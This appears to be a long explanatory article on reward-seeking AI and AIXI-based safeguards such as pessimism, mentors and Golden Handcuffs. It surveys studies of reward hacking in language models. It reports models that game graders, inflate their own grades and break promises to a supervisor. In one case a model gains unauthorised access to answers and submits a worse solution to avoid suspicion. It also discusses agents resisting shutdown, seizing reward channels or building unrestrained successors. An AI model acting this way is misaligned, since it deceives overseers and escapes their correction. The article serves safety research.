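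Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step under every hypothesis, and the agent is considering rerouting the wire that carries its reward. It assigns 90% probability to a hypothesis in which rerouting yields 1 per step forever, 7% to one in which it yields 0.85, and 3% to one in which it yields 0.

| Agent | Value it assigns to rerouting the wire | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, which averages all three | 0.96 | Reroutes the wire |
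| Pessimist with β = 95%, which drops the least likely | 0.85 | Reroutes the wire |
| Pessimist with β = 98%, which keeps all three | 0 | Works honestly |

A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor's policy at random, according to their current weights. It then calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every available policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of calling the mentor falls to zero.

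Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the real world has a hypothetical twin that behaves identically until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen can lower the twin's weight relative to the real world's. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the hypotheses the agent considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or calls the mentor.

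The earlier plan to punish only tampering also relied on a punishing world, but the designers had to write a program that recognised tampering. Here, the agent's hypotheses already include a twin for every event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The designers therefore don't need to know which event to fear, as long as they have a mentor who would not cause it.

The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

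(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the real world's starting weight and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of it. If the twin's description is ten bits longer, c might be about 1/1,000. With a w of 2^(−100), keeping the risk below 1% would require 1 − β to be smaller than 10^(−35). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the real world gains weight before the agent takes over. If w had risen to 50% by then, a β of about 99.9995% would be enough.

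Even extreme pessimism doesn't make the agent behave like its mentor. In one example, choosing heads brings a reward of 1 and choosing tails brings 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β. An observer will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the choices are not fair coin tosses, which would be unlikely to happen if the mentor alone were choosing. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the safety theorem implies that the mentor will probably make the choice that convinces the observer. The theorem restricts only who takes the last step toward a new kind of event, so the agent may still take the steps that lead up to it.

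### Staying close to a human policy

Developers of language models commonly take a different precaution. They train a network to predict what people write, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward while limiting how far it departs from the original predictor. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions give an observer that they came from the agent and not the predictor. If the predictor would stay silent throughout one conversation in 22,000, an agent that always stays silent has a divergence of about 10 nats (units of evidence based on natural logarithms).

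This limit would work well if the predictor were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. It rules out any action to which the predictor gives zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite. But *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a careful predictor that learns from examples can't be certain what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation. It has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can pick out those actions.

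Their theorem pairs each hypothesis about the person with a second one, in which the person behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximises the agent's reward from then on. The second hypothesis needs extra code to describe the reward, the event and a search for a good policy. If this code takes 30 bits, the predictor gives the second hypothesis at least 2^(−30) times the weight of the first. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly maximal reward for a total penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues.

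Giving the predictor more examples of human behaviour barely helps. It becomes more accurate in familiar situations, but the bound still applies whenever something simple happens for the first time. Cohen and colleagues proved that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

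To test whether a real network behaves this way, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher. A copy of Mixtral without this training played the student, and a separate program rewarded the teacher according to how positive each student reply sounded. They allowed the teacher a fixed total divergence from the original Mixtral over each conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

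The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and a conversation in which both stayed silent could contain many such replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it to establish the silence and almost none to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher used almost all of it moving towards silence, with only moderate success. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

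In longer conversations, the teacher was silent about as often with the smaller budget and more often with the larger one, even though the same total budget allowed less divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They infer that the trained model diverged much more from human behaviour than from the network's prediction of that behaviour.

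The experiment supports the claim that a reward-seeker can find simple behaviour that its predictor failed to rule out. The teacher's silence was ordinary reward hacking, since the teacher did not tamper with the scoring program. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether plans for seizing a reward channel are simple enough to exploit in the same way. It also used Mixtral, which is not an explicit Bayesian predictor.

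The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It considers several probable models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. For example, if it is considering two models that disagree about what the person would do when an unfamiliar alarm sounds, it gives each action the lower of the two probabilities.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
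|---|---|---|---|
| Call a supervisor | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Reset the alarm | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 70%, and the imitator asks a human for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true model of the person is among those the imitator considers, it is never more likely than the person to take any given action. So an agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the person. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, and that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may prevent it from doing much better than humans.

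### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a way to produce similar caution without searching for the worst case or limiting divergence. Their agent averages over its hypotheses, as AIXI does, but the hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designers. Real rewards always stay between 0 and 1, so with L = 999 they occupy only the top thousandth of the range that the agent considers possible.

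Suppose honest work brings 0.8 per step, and the agent expects tampering to bring 1 per step unless it leads to −999 forever. If it gives that outcome a probability p, tampering is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−999) = 1 − 1,000p

Honest work is better once p exceeds 0.02%. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI gave up the same opportunity only when it assigned permanent punishment a probability above 20%.

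If the agent comes to fear −999 whatever it does, it has no safe alternative to fall back on. The designers then want someone else to act. At each step t, the agent follows these rules:

1. If a mentor is partway through a period of control, that mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect from any policy. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
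3. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor instead takes control for ln(t) / (6 × (1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's example.
4. If no mentor takes over, the agent acts by AIXI's rule.

The formula above gives the threshold for the second rule. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −999 forever and could receive at most 1 otherwise, its value is at most 1 − 1,000p, which falls to −1 when p reaches 0.2%. In general, assigning probability 2/(L + 1) to receiving −L forever is enough to make the agent call a mentor.

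### How often the mentors take over

An agent that feared disaster at every step would never do anything itself. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, if real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps that trigger the second rule is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the real world's starting weight. With L = 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), this gives 999 × 100 × 69.3, or about 6.9 million steps over the agent's whole life. At one step per second, they would add up to 80 days.

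The value can reach −1 only if the agent gives negative or missing rewards enough probability in the fairly near future. When that prediction turns out to be wrong, the hypotheses behind it lose weight to the one that describes the real world. The bound holds because that hypothesis can gain only a limited amount of weight. The bound is proportional to the length of the real world's description, so a world that takes a million bits to describe would allow about 69 billion steps at which the value reaches −1.

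The periods of random mentoring are separate and can take up much more time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule is as follows.

| Step | Chance that a mentor period starts | Length of the period | Share of steps under mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | About 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | About 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | About 4% |

The share eventually falls to zero, but a human mentor could hardly work for that long, so the mentor would probably have to be another trusted AI policy.

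In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better. Its shortfall at each step is how far its value falls below the best mentor's when both start from the same situation. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the squared shortfalls over the first T steps add up to at most order T^(2/3) × ln(T). This grows more slowly than T, so the average squared shortfall shrinks to zero. The comparison always starts from the current situation, so it doesn't count lasting damage from earlier mistakes.

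The constants in the bound are enormous, however. The sum of squared shortfalls can never exceed T, because each is at most 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T. With one mentor and the numbers used above, that takes about 2 × 10^25 steps. The agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Why unfamiliar moments bring in a mentor

The safety theorem requires a measure of how unfamiliar a moment is. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which other researchers introduced in 2017 and 2018. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment.

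The moment when somebody first covers the camera has low stopping complexity, because "halt the first time the camera is covered" is a short program. An ordinary afternoon in the middle of a long job has no distinguishing feature, so a program that halts then may have to specify the full step number. Low stopping complexity therefore means high novelty. An event becomes less novel as it recurs, because the program has to specify which occurrence to halt at.

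The related stopping probability is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt at exactly this moment. Short programs contribute most to it, so unfamiliar moments have a high stopping probability. The stopping probabilities of all the moments in one history add up to less than 1, so fewer than 1,000 moments can have a stopping probability above 0.1%.

The theorem shows that whenever the stopping probability is at least C/(L + 1), for some fixed constant C, the agent's value is −1 or lower and a mentor acts. It also shows that when the agent acts for itself, its action never creates a moment unfamiliar enough for the stopping probability to reach that threshold.

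To prove this, Ebtekar and Cohen combine two programs. One generates the world as the agent has known it so far, and the other reads the history and halts at the present moment. Some short additional code runs them together and replaces every reward with −L once the second program halts. The combined program fits all past experience, so the agent has no evidence against it.

AIXI's prior is equivalent to choosing programs at random, bit by bit, so if the extra code takes b bits, the agent assigns permanent −L a probability of at least 2^(−b) times the stopping probability. When this product reaches 2/(L + 1), the agent's value is at most −1. The same calculation applies just after the agent picks an action. If the best action led to such an unfamiliar moment, the agent's value would already have been −1 or lower, so a mentor would have been in control.

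It follows that the agent will never be the first to cause a given event if L is at least 2^(K + C′), where K is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event and C′ is another constant. L has to double for each extra bit of K. An L of 999 guarantees protection only against events for which K and C′ total less than ten bits, which is far too few to describe covering a camera. For 100 bits, L would have to be about 10^30, and the bound on safety deferrals would rise to about 10^34 steps. The agent may be more cautious than these guarantees require, but guaranteeing protection against events this complex would take an impractically large L.

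The guarantee is still tighter than the one for the 2020 pessimist, because it doesn't weaken as the real world becomes more complicated. How well it protects against tampering depends on what the mentors have done. If a mentor once covered the camera to clean the lens, covering the camera is no longer unprecedented. The agent would still be wary of covering it when nobody is cleaning, but that event takes more bits to describe.

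### Reward ranges and the wish to survive

Changing the range of rewards can also change how an agent values its own death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the probability that percepts stop as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They show that, under the usual value formula, death is then equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody programmed that value into the agent.

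AIXI would guard its shutdown button if rewards were positive and press it if they were negative, because its formula assigns death a reward of 0. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would normally leave an agent's preferences unchanged, but here the reward for death stays at 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the reward for work falls from 0.8 per step, which is better than death, to −0.2, which is worse.

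Martin and colleagues proved this for an agent that knows its environment from the start. AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and surviving makes it underestimate the danger. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of death. AIXI also considers a safe world with the same percepts but no risk. Each step it survives lowers the weight of the dangerous world by 1% relative to the safe one. After 500 steps, that relative weight has fallen to 0.7% of its initial value. Only death could count as evidence for the dangerous world, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as stepping off a cliff, would kill it.

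Golden Handcuffs leaves the real rewards between 0 and 1 but extends the imagined ones down to −L. Ebtekar and Cohen count missing rewards as 0, so death, which ends the agent's percepts, is as bad as the worst real reward but much better than the imagined disaster. If such an agent expected a value of −0.5 from every other action, it would choose one that it was sure would end its percepts. They also suggest a variant that counts missing rewards as −L, which would make the agent rate death as badly as the imagined disaster. They expect their theorems to hold for any default value from −L to 1, so designers would have to decide separately how much the agent should want to survive.

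Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that preferred death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, ideally before it could threaten people. They acknowledged that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous. A mentor who takes control can shut the agent down without giving it a reason to seek its own destruction.

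### What the safeguards leave open

Nobody can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because it uses AIXI's uncomputable prior. The 2020 pessimist can work with a smaller set of hypotheses, but then it protects only against events that a program can recognise quickly. Ebtekar and Cohen describe even this version as very slow, and they hope that developers can adapt neural networks instead. But the guarantee requires the agent to give weight to disasters for which it has no evidence, and a network trained to predict what usually happens might give them none.

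The agent also can't distinguish harmful unprecedented events from beneficial ones. Suppose its experiments are about to produce the first cure for some disease. If "a patient recovers from this disease" is a simple enough event, a mentor has to take the step that brings it about. If no mentor knows how, the patient stays ill. More capable or more adventurous mentors would help, but designers would then have to show that those mentors are safe.

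Mentors only need to know something safe to do, which is easier than supervising an agent by spotting and blocking every dangerous action. Knowing what is safe could still be hard in a situation the mentor would never have entered. As in the coin example, the agent may have spent a long time moving towards something new through individually familiar steps. The guarantee keeps the agent from taking the final step, but it doesn't ensure that a safe action is still available when the mentor takes over.

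The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took control of the original might then be unable to stop the successor. If launching another agent were unprecedented and simple enough to describe, then by the theorem the agent would leave that step to a mentor. But mentors who routinely write and run programs would already have set a precedent for much of that step. Ebtekar and Cohen leave preventing unsafe successors to future work.

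## Whether trained AI systems resemble AIXI

Golden Handcuffs and the other safeguards restrain an agent that seeks reward. AIXI seeks reward by definition, but developers don't write a goal into a neural network this way. They train the network on tasks, then have to work out what it pursues from its behaviour or internal workings.

AIXI Labs expects that agents that plan far ahead and keep learning will approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. Its founders are unsure what path such agents would take and how close they would get, and list four open questions.

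The first question is how to model agents that are part of the world and reason about themselves as they improve, which AIXI can't do. The founders also ask how limits on computing power and model size affect a learner's preference for simple explanations. A short program can take a very long time to run, so a limited learner may settle on a longer one that runs faster. This could matter for tampering, because a difference of a few bits in length can decide whether an agent finds the signal hypothesis worth testing.

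The other two questions concern prediction. The universal prior's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output, and the founders don't know how an ideal predictor would correct for this. They also don't know whether some other predictor that is computable in the limit would predict better than Solomonoff's. If one does, powerful learners might approach that predictor instead.

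Wyeth, one of the founders, provisionally takes the more modest position that AIXI is the simplest model that contains the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if no real system ever came close to AIXI.

The commenter who objected to the launch announcement accepts that somebody could define a series of agents that approaches something like AIXI. For example, each agent could consider every program up to a certain length and run each one for a limited time, with both limits increasing from one agent to the next. But the commenter sees little reason to believe that the usual training methods produce such a series.

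In a comment, a member of AIXI Labs called large language models the best known approximation of AIXI. The comparison is most plausible for prediction, since a language model first learns to predict text of almost every kind. It is much less clear that later training adds AIXI's other half, a planner that maximises reward.

### What reward does to a neural network

AIXI receives reward as part of each percept and chooses actions by predicting the reward they will lead to. In the usual reinforcement learning for language models, the model doesn't receive the reward. A training program has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the network to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

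Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a trained system without necessarily becoming its goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats an example credited to Turner, in which a robot that gets reward for picking up rubbish might learn the routine "if there is rubbish in the middle of my view, grab it". The routine earns plenty of reward, but nothing in it refers to reward, so the robot has no motive to interfere with the computer that records its reward.

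The "behavioral selection model", published by the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes training as a process in which patterns of behaviour compete for control of the network. A pattern's chance of ending up in control depends on how likely the network was to have it initially and how much training strengthens it. This resembles Bayes' rule, except that the weights apply to patterns of behaviour, whereas AIXI assigns weights to hypotheses about the world.

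Suppose that in 1% of its attempts at programming problems, a model first works out what the grader will check. These attempts succeed 90% of the time, and the others 60%. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of the first kind to the second grows by half each round, and the first kind becomes the majority after 12 rounds. If it started at one attempt in a million, this would take 35 rounds. If the model never makes such an attempt, this training can't make them more common.

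AIXI can work out that tampering would increase its reward before ever trying it. Training strengthens only what a network has already done, so a network that has never tampered has no habit of tampering. Turner gives a strong argument against assuming that every system trained with reward must want reward. But a network could also learn a general habit of finding out what increases reward and doing it, which could lead it to methods it has never tried.

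Inner alignment is the problem of whether a trained system adopts the goal its training rewarded. One reader of Wyeth's comparison of safety approaches objected that the AIXI model leaves out this problem by assuming that designers can give an agent any goal they like. Wyeth replied that a malign hypothesis can make AIXI behave much like a system with the wrong goal, but he admitted that thinking in terms of AIXI leads him to work less on giving machines the right values and more on controlling them. Theorems about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the long run, if at all, and the constants they leave out could be large enough to prevent a precise match with human values.

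### Three ways a system might stop pursuing reward

Wyeth doubts that Turner's argument will remain as strong. Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of what AI systems can do, and laboratories want systems that work on longer tasks and learn as they go. Such a system would probably be updated many times based on reward during a task lasting weeks. A competent system could infer from these updates how well it was doing, and developers might show it the rewards to make it easier to steer. Its situation would then be much like AIXI's.

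It might still pursue something else, and Wyeth describes three ways this could happen:

1. After training ends, rewards may no longer change the system in the same way. Whatever it learned to pursue may stop making sense, with unpredictable results.
2. A system that becomes far more intelligent may reflect on itself and stop caring about reward, perhaps on realising that rewards are just physical events. It might go on collecting them so that nobody retrains it, and act on its new goal at the first good opportunity.
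3. The system may have wanted a stand-in for reward all along. It behaves as a reward-seeker would until something unusual, such as a new year or a very strange prompt, separates the two.

Discussions with Cohen have made Wyeth doubt the second possibility and especially the third. A competent system will have gone through several large changes during training, from predicting text to doing many kinds of task and then to learning on the job, and pursuing reward worked in all of them. Neural networks are worrying because they generalise well, and Wyeth thinks that if they do, their behaviour should come to resemble AIXI's. He also questions why a change of date would disrupt a system's goal but not its abilities.

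The comparison between goals and abilities isn't exact. A robot that forgets how to open doors will bump into one and can learn from the failure. But if it starts to want something other than reward, it may succeed at everything it tries, and only another round of reward or a person who notices can correct it. Training might also favour several goals equally. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads directly to the behaviour training favours. But other goals share these properties, such as wanting whatever causes a pattern of behaviour to be kept in the finished system.

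Wyeth isn't confident in his own reply, and says it would be wrong to proceed as if there were no problem. A system with some other goal wouldn't be safe either. It might ignore the reward channel and still resist correction, and a safeguard that works through expected reward, such as Golden Handcuffs, would not restrain it.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Working out what earns reward is useful in every training environment, while a habit that works in one may be useless in another. *Physics of RL* therefore hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and explores this with a toy mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. The diversity required increases by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

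As a simplified example, suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every pattern that earns reward in that round. Reward-seeking earns reward in every environment. Each environment also has its own successful habit, which starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. The developers can run 20 rounds in total.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of reward-seeking compared with each habit |
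|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10 | About 1 |
| 4 | 5 | About 33 |
| 10 | 2 | About 262 |

With ten environments, each habit doubles only twice, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times. The amount of training is the same in every row.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

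*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose. In the programming example above, the equation reduces to

change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

and gives a rise from 1% to about 1.5% in the first round. The trait doesn't have to cause the success. In the paper's simplest test, reward depended only on the quality of an action, and the trait was merely correlated with quality. Positively correlated traits spread, negatively correlated ones declined, and the equation tracked the changes very closely. A model might therefore think about its grader more and more often just because its better attempts happen to include such thoughts.

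These calculations explain how a general strategy can overtake narrow habits. They don't determine which general strategy will win, because trying to do what the user wants also works in most environments. If both strategies earn reward in all 20 rounds, their relative strength stays the same. If the grader rewards the wrong thing in four of the rounds, reward-seeking doubles 20 times and serving the user doubles only 16 times, so reward-seeking gains a factor of 2⁴, or 16. Serving the user could still win if it started far enough ahead, and a model that has learned from human writing may well start that way. These calculations can't replace measuring what a trained model does.

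### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend. Honest rewards similarly fail to distinguish the intended hypothesis from the signal hypothesis, but that uncertainty is about an agent's beliefs. When the uncertainty is about a model's goal, experimenters can resolve it by changing the model's beliefs.

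In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for reward-seeking. The versions were saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learned that its grader rewards one thing and that some other authority wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that the copies' behaviour differs in the direction each was taught its grader rewards.

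The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested. They also couldn't describe only the grader, because a model that learns that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please the users.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes tests on three matters of programming style where neither choice is correct, such as single or double quotation marks. Besides the grader, the authorities in the tests were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training progressed. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models had not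 just become more responsive to authority in general.

In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One set of documents taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The other set taught it that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

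| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much discussion of honesty made both versions somewhat more honest, so the difference between their rates is more informative than either rate alone. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

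They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to graders, possibly because the original model already leaned towards graders. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. On one question of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

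This is good evidence that the later o3 versions acted on their beliefs about the grader, even when these conflicted with what they had learned their developers wanted. It doesn't show why they cared about the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. AIXI is the first kind, and the second of Wyeth's three possibilities describes the other.

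The result may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training was probably much smaller in scale than o3's, so both findings may be right, but nobody has shown how much training, or what kind, produces the effect.

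Reward-seeking can also depend on the setting. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that this "Hacker Opus" cheated inventively at graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, and did such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Hacker Opus apparently behaved differently when it wasn't being graded, which AIXI cannot do because every percept it receives includes a reward.

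### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to give a model control over its reward is to let it choose the number. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves that a reward-maximiser would exploit this. If giving itself top marks always brings a reward of 1 and honest work brings at most 0.8, each step of honest work loses at least 0.2. Later rewards cannot make up the loss, because the model could have received the maximum at every later step anyway. The result holds for every discount factor, since this kind of tampering needs no preparation and cannot fail.

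They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles. In two of the three conditions, the model graded its own answer.

| Condition | Self-grade | Source of the reward | How far self-grades exceeded the true score on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
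| Control | No | True score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | True score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95. Its true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can learn the task and exploit the grading at the same time.

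The 0.55 in the honest condition is also large, even though those grades earned no reward. Africa and Ting attribute it to overconfidence. Part of it may come from the scoring method, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is the fair measure of how much control over the reward added.

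Both models learned to tamper, in the sense that they produced their reward without doing the work. But Turner's account explains this just as well as AIXI does. Some grades were higher than others by chance, and training repeatedly made the higher ones more common. A model with no idea that its grades affected anything would have learned the same behavior. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* is therefore evidence about what training selects, but it doesn't show whether the models wanted reward.

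*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found similar behaviour in a wider range of settings. Language models trained in four games with hidden loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering and one that relied on self-evaluation, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### From pleasing a grader to taking it over

A model that writes double quotation marks because it thinks a grader likes them is still far from AIXI guarding its reward channel. AIXI maximizes reward over its whole future, and it would plan in advance how to control the channel and accept a loss now to do so later. Neither Højmark's experiment nor the self-grading one tested for any of this, because the models in Højmark's never had a chance to gain lasting control of the grader and those in the self-grading study had control from the start.

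Some observed behaviour comes closer to AIXI's. Højmark and colleagues report that both early and late versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it, in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also describe a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to extract information about the secret tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

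In the last case, the model both interfered and concealed what it did, as theorists predict an agent would when planning to take control of its reward. But the model did this to do well on one task. None of these reports describes a model giving up reward on its current task to secure reward on later ones, which would be much stronger evidence of AIXI-like planning.

Newer models also cheat less, at least in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while models from several other developers had rates of at least 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent that met 100 separate opportunities would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because a model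 that is trying to score well has every reason to behave well in a test that penalizes cheating.

### Short tasks and protected graders

AIXI receives reward continually over a single lifetime, and the reward channel is part of the world it acts on. The commenter on AIXI Labs' announcement points out that developers have instead settled on training a model first on text and then on separate episodes, each with its own score, while keeping the reward channel relatively secure. The commenter thinks these choices have lasted because they help reward convey what people want. A short episode is easier to judge, and a model that has learned from human text may generalise more predictably.

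Dividing training into separate episodes also limits the behavior it can select. Suppose an attempt at a task normally scores 0.8. In one attempt, the model ignores the task and alters the scoring program so that every later attempt will score 1. That attempt scores 0, so training makes the sabotage less likely. The later attempts all score 1 whatever the model does, so training does not favor any of them over the others, and the sabotage gets no credit for their scores. An AIXI that treated each attempt as one step and had a discount factor of 0.99 would value the same plan at 0.99 and honest work at 0.8, so it would carry out the plan.

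Training in episodes still reinforces tampering that raises reward within the episode, such as copying answers from an exposed test file. And if a model has somehow come to want reward in later episodes too, it could still try sabotage once, even though training doesn't reinforce it. BoMAI's guarantee depends on the agent caring only about reward in the current episode, and training in episodes only makes such a goal more likely.

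A reward channel can be secure in some ways and not in others. If the grader runs on a separate computer, a model may be unable to alter its score but still learn to fool the grader with a convincing answer. Some versions of o3 were able to read their grading programs, so the separation was incomplete in at least some of their environments.

Both protections would weaken in the kind of system Wyeth expects laboratories to build. The commenter replies that developers will lengthen tasks and add continual learning only if reward still conveys what they want. But developers might not notice in time that it had stopped doing so. If a system worked on a project for six weeks and its final score reinforced everything it had done, a day spent in the first week gaining access to the scoring computer could be reinforced as much as a day of honest work.
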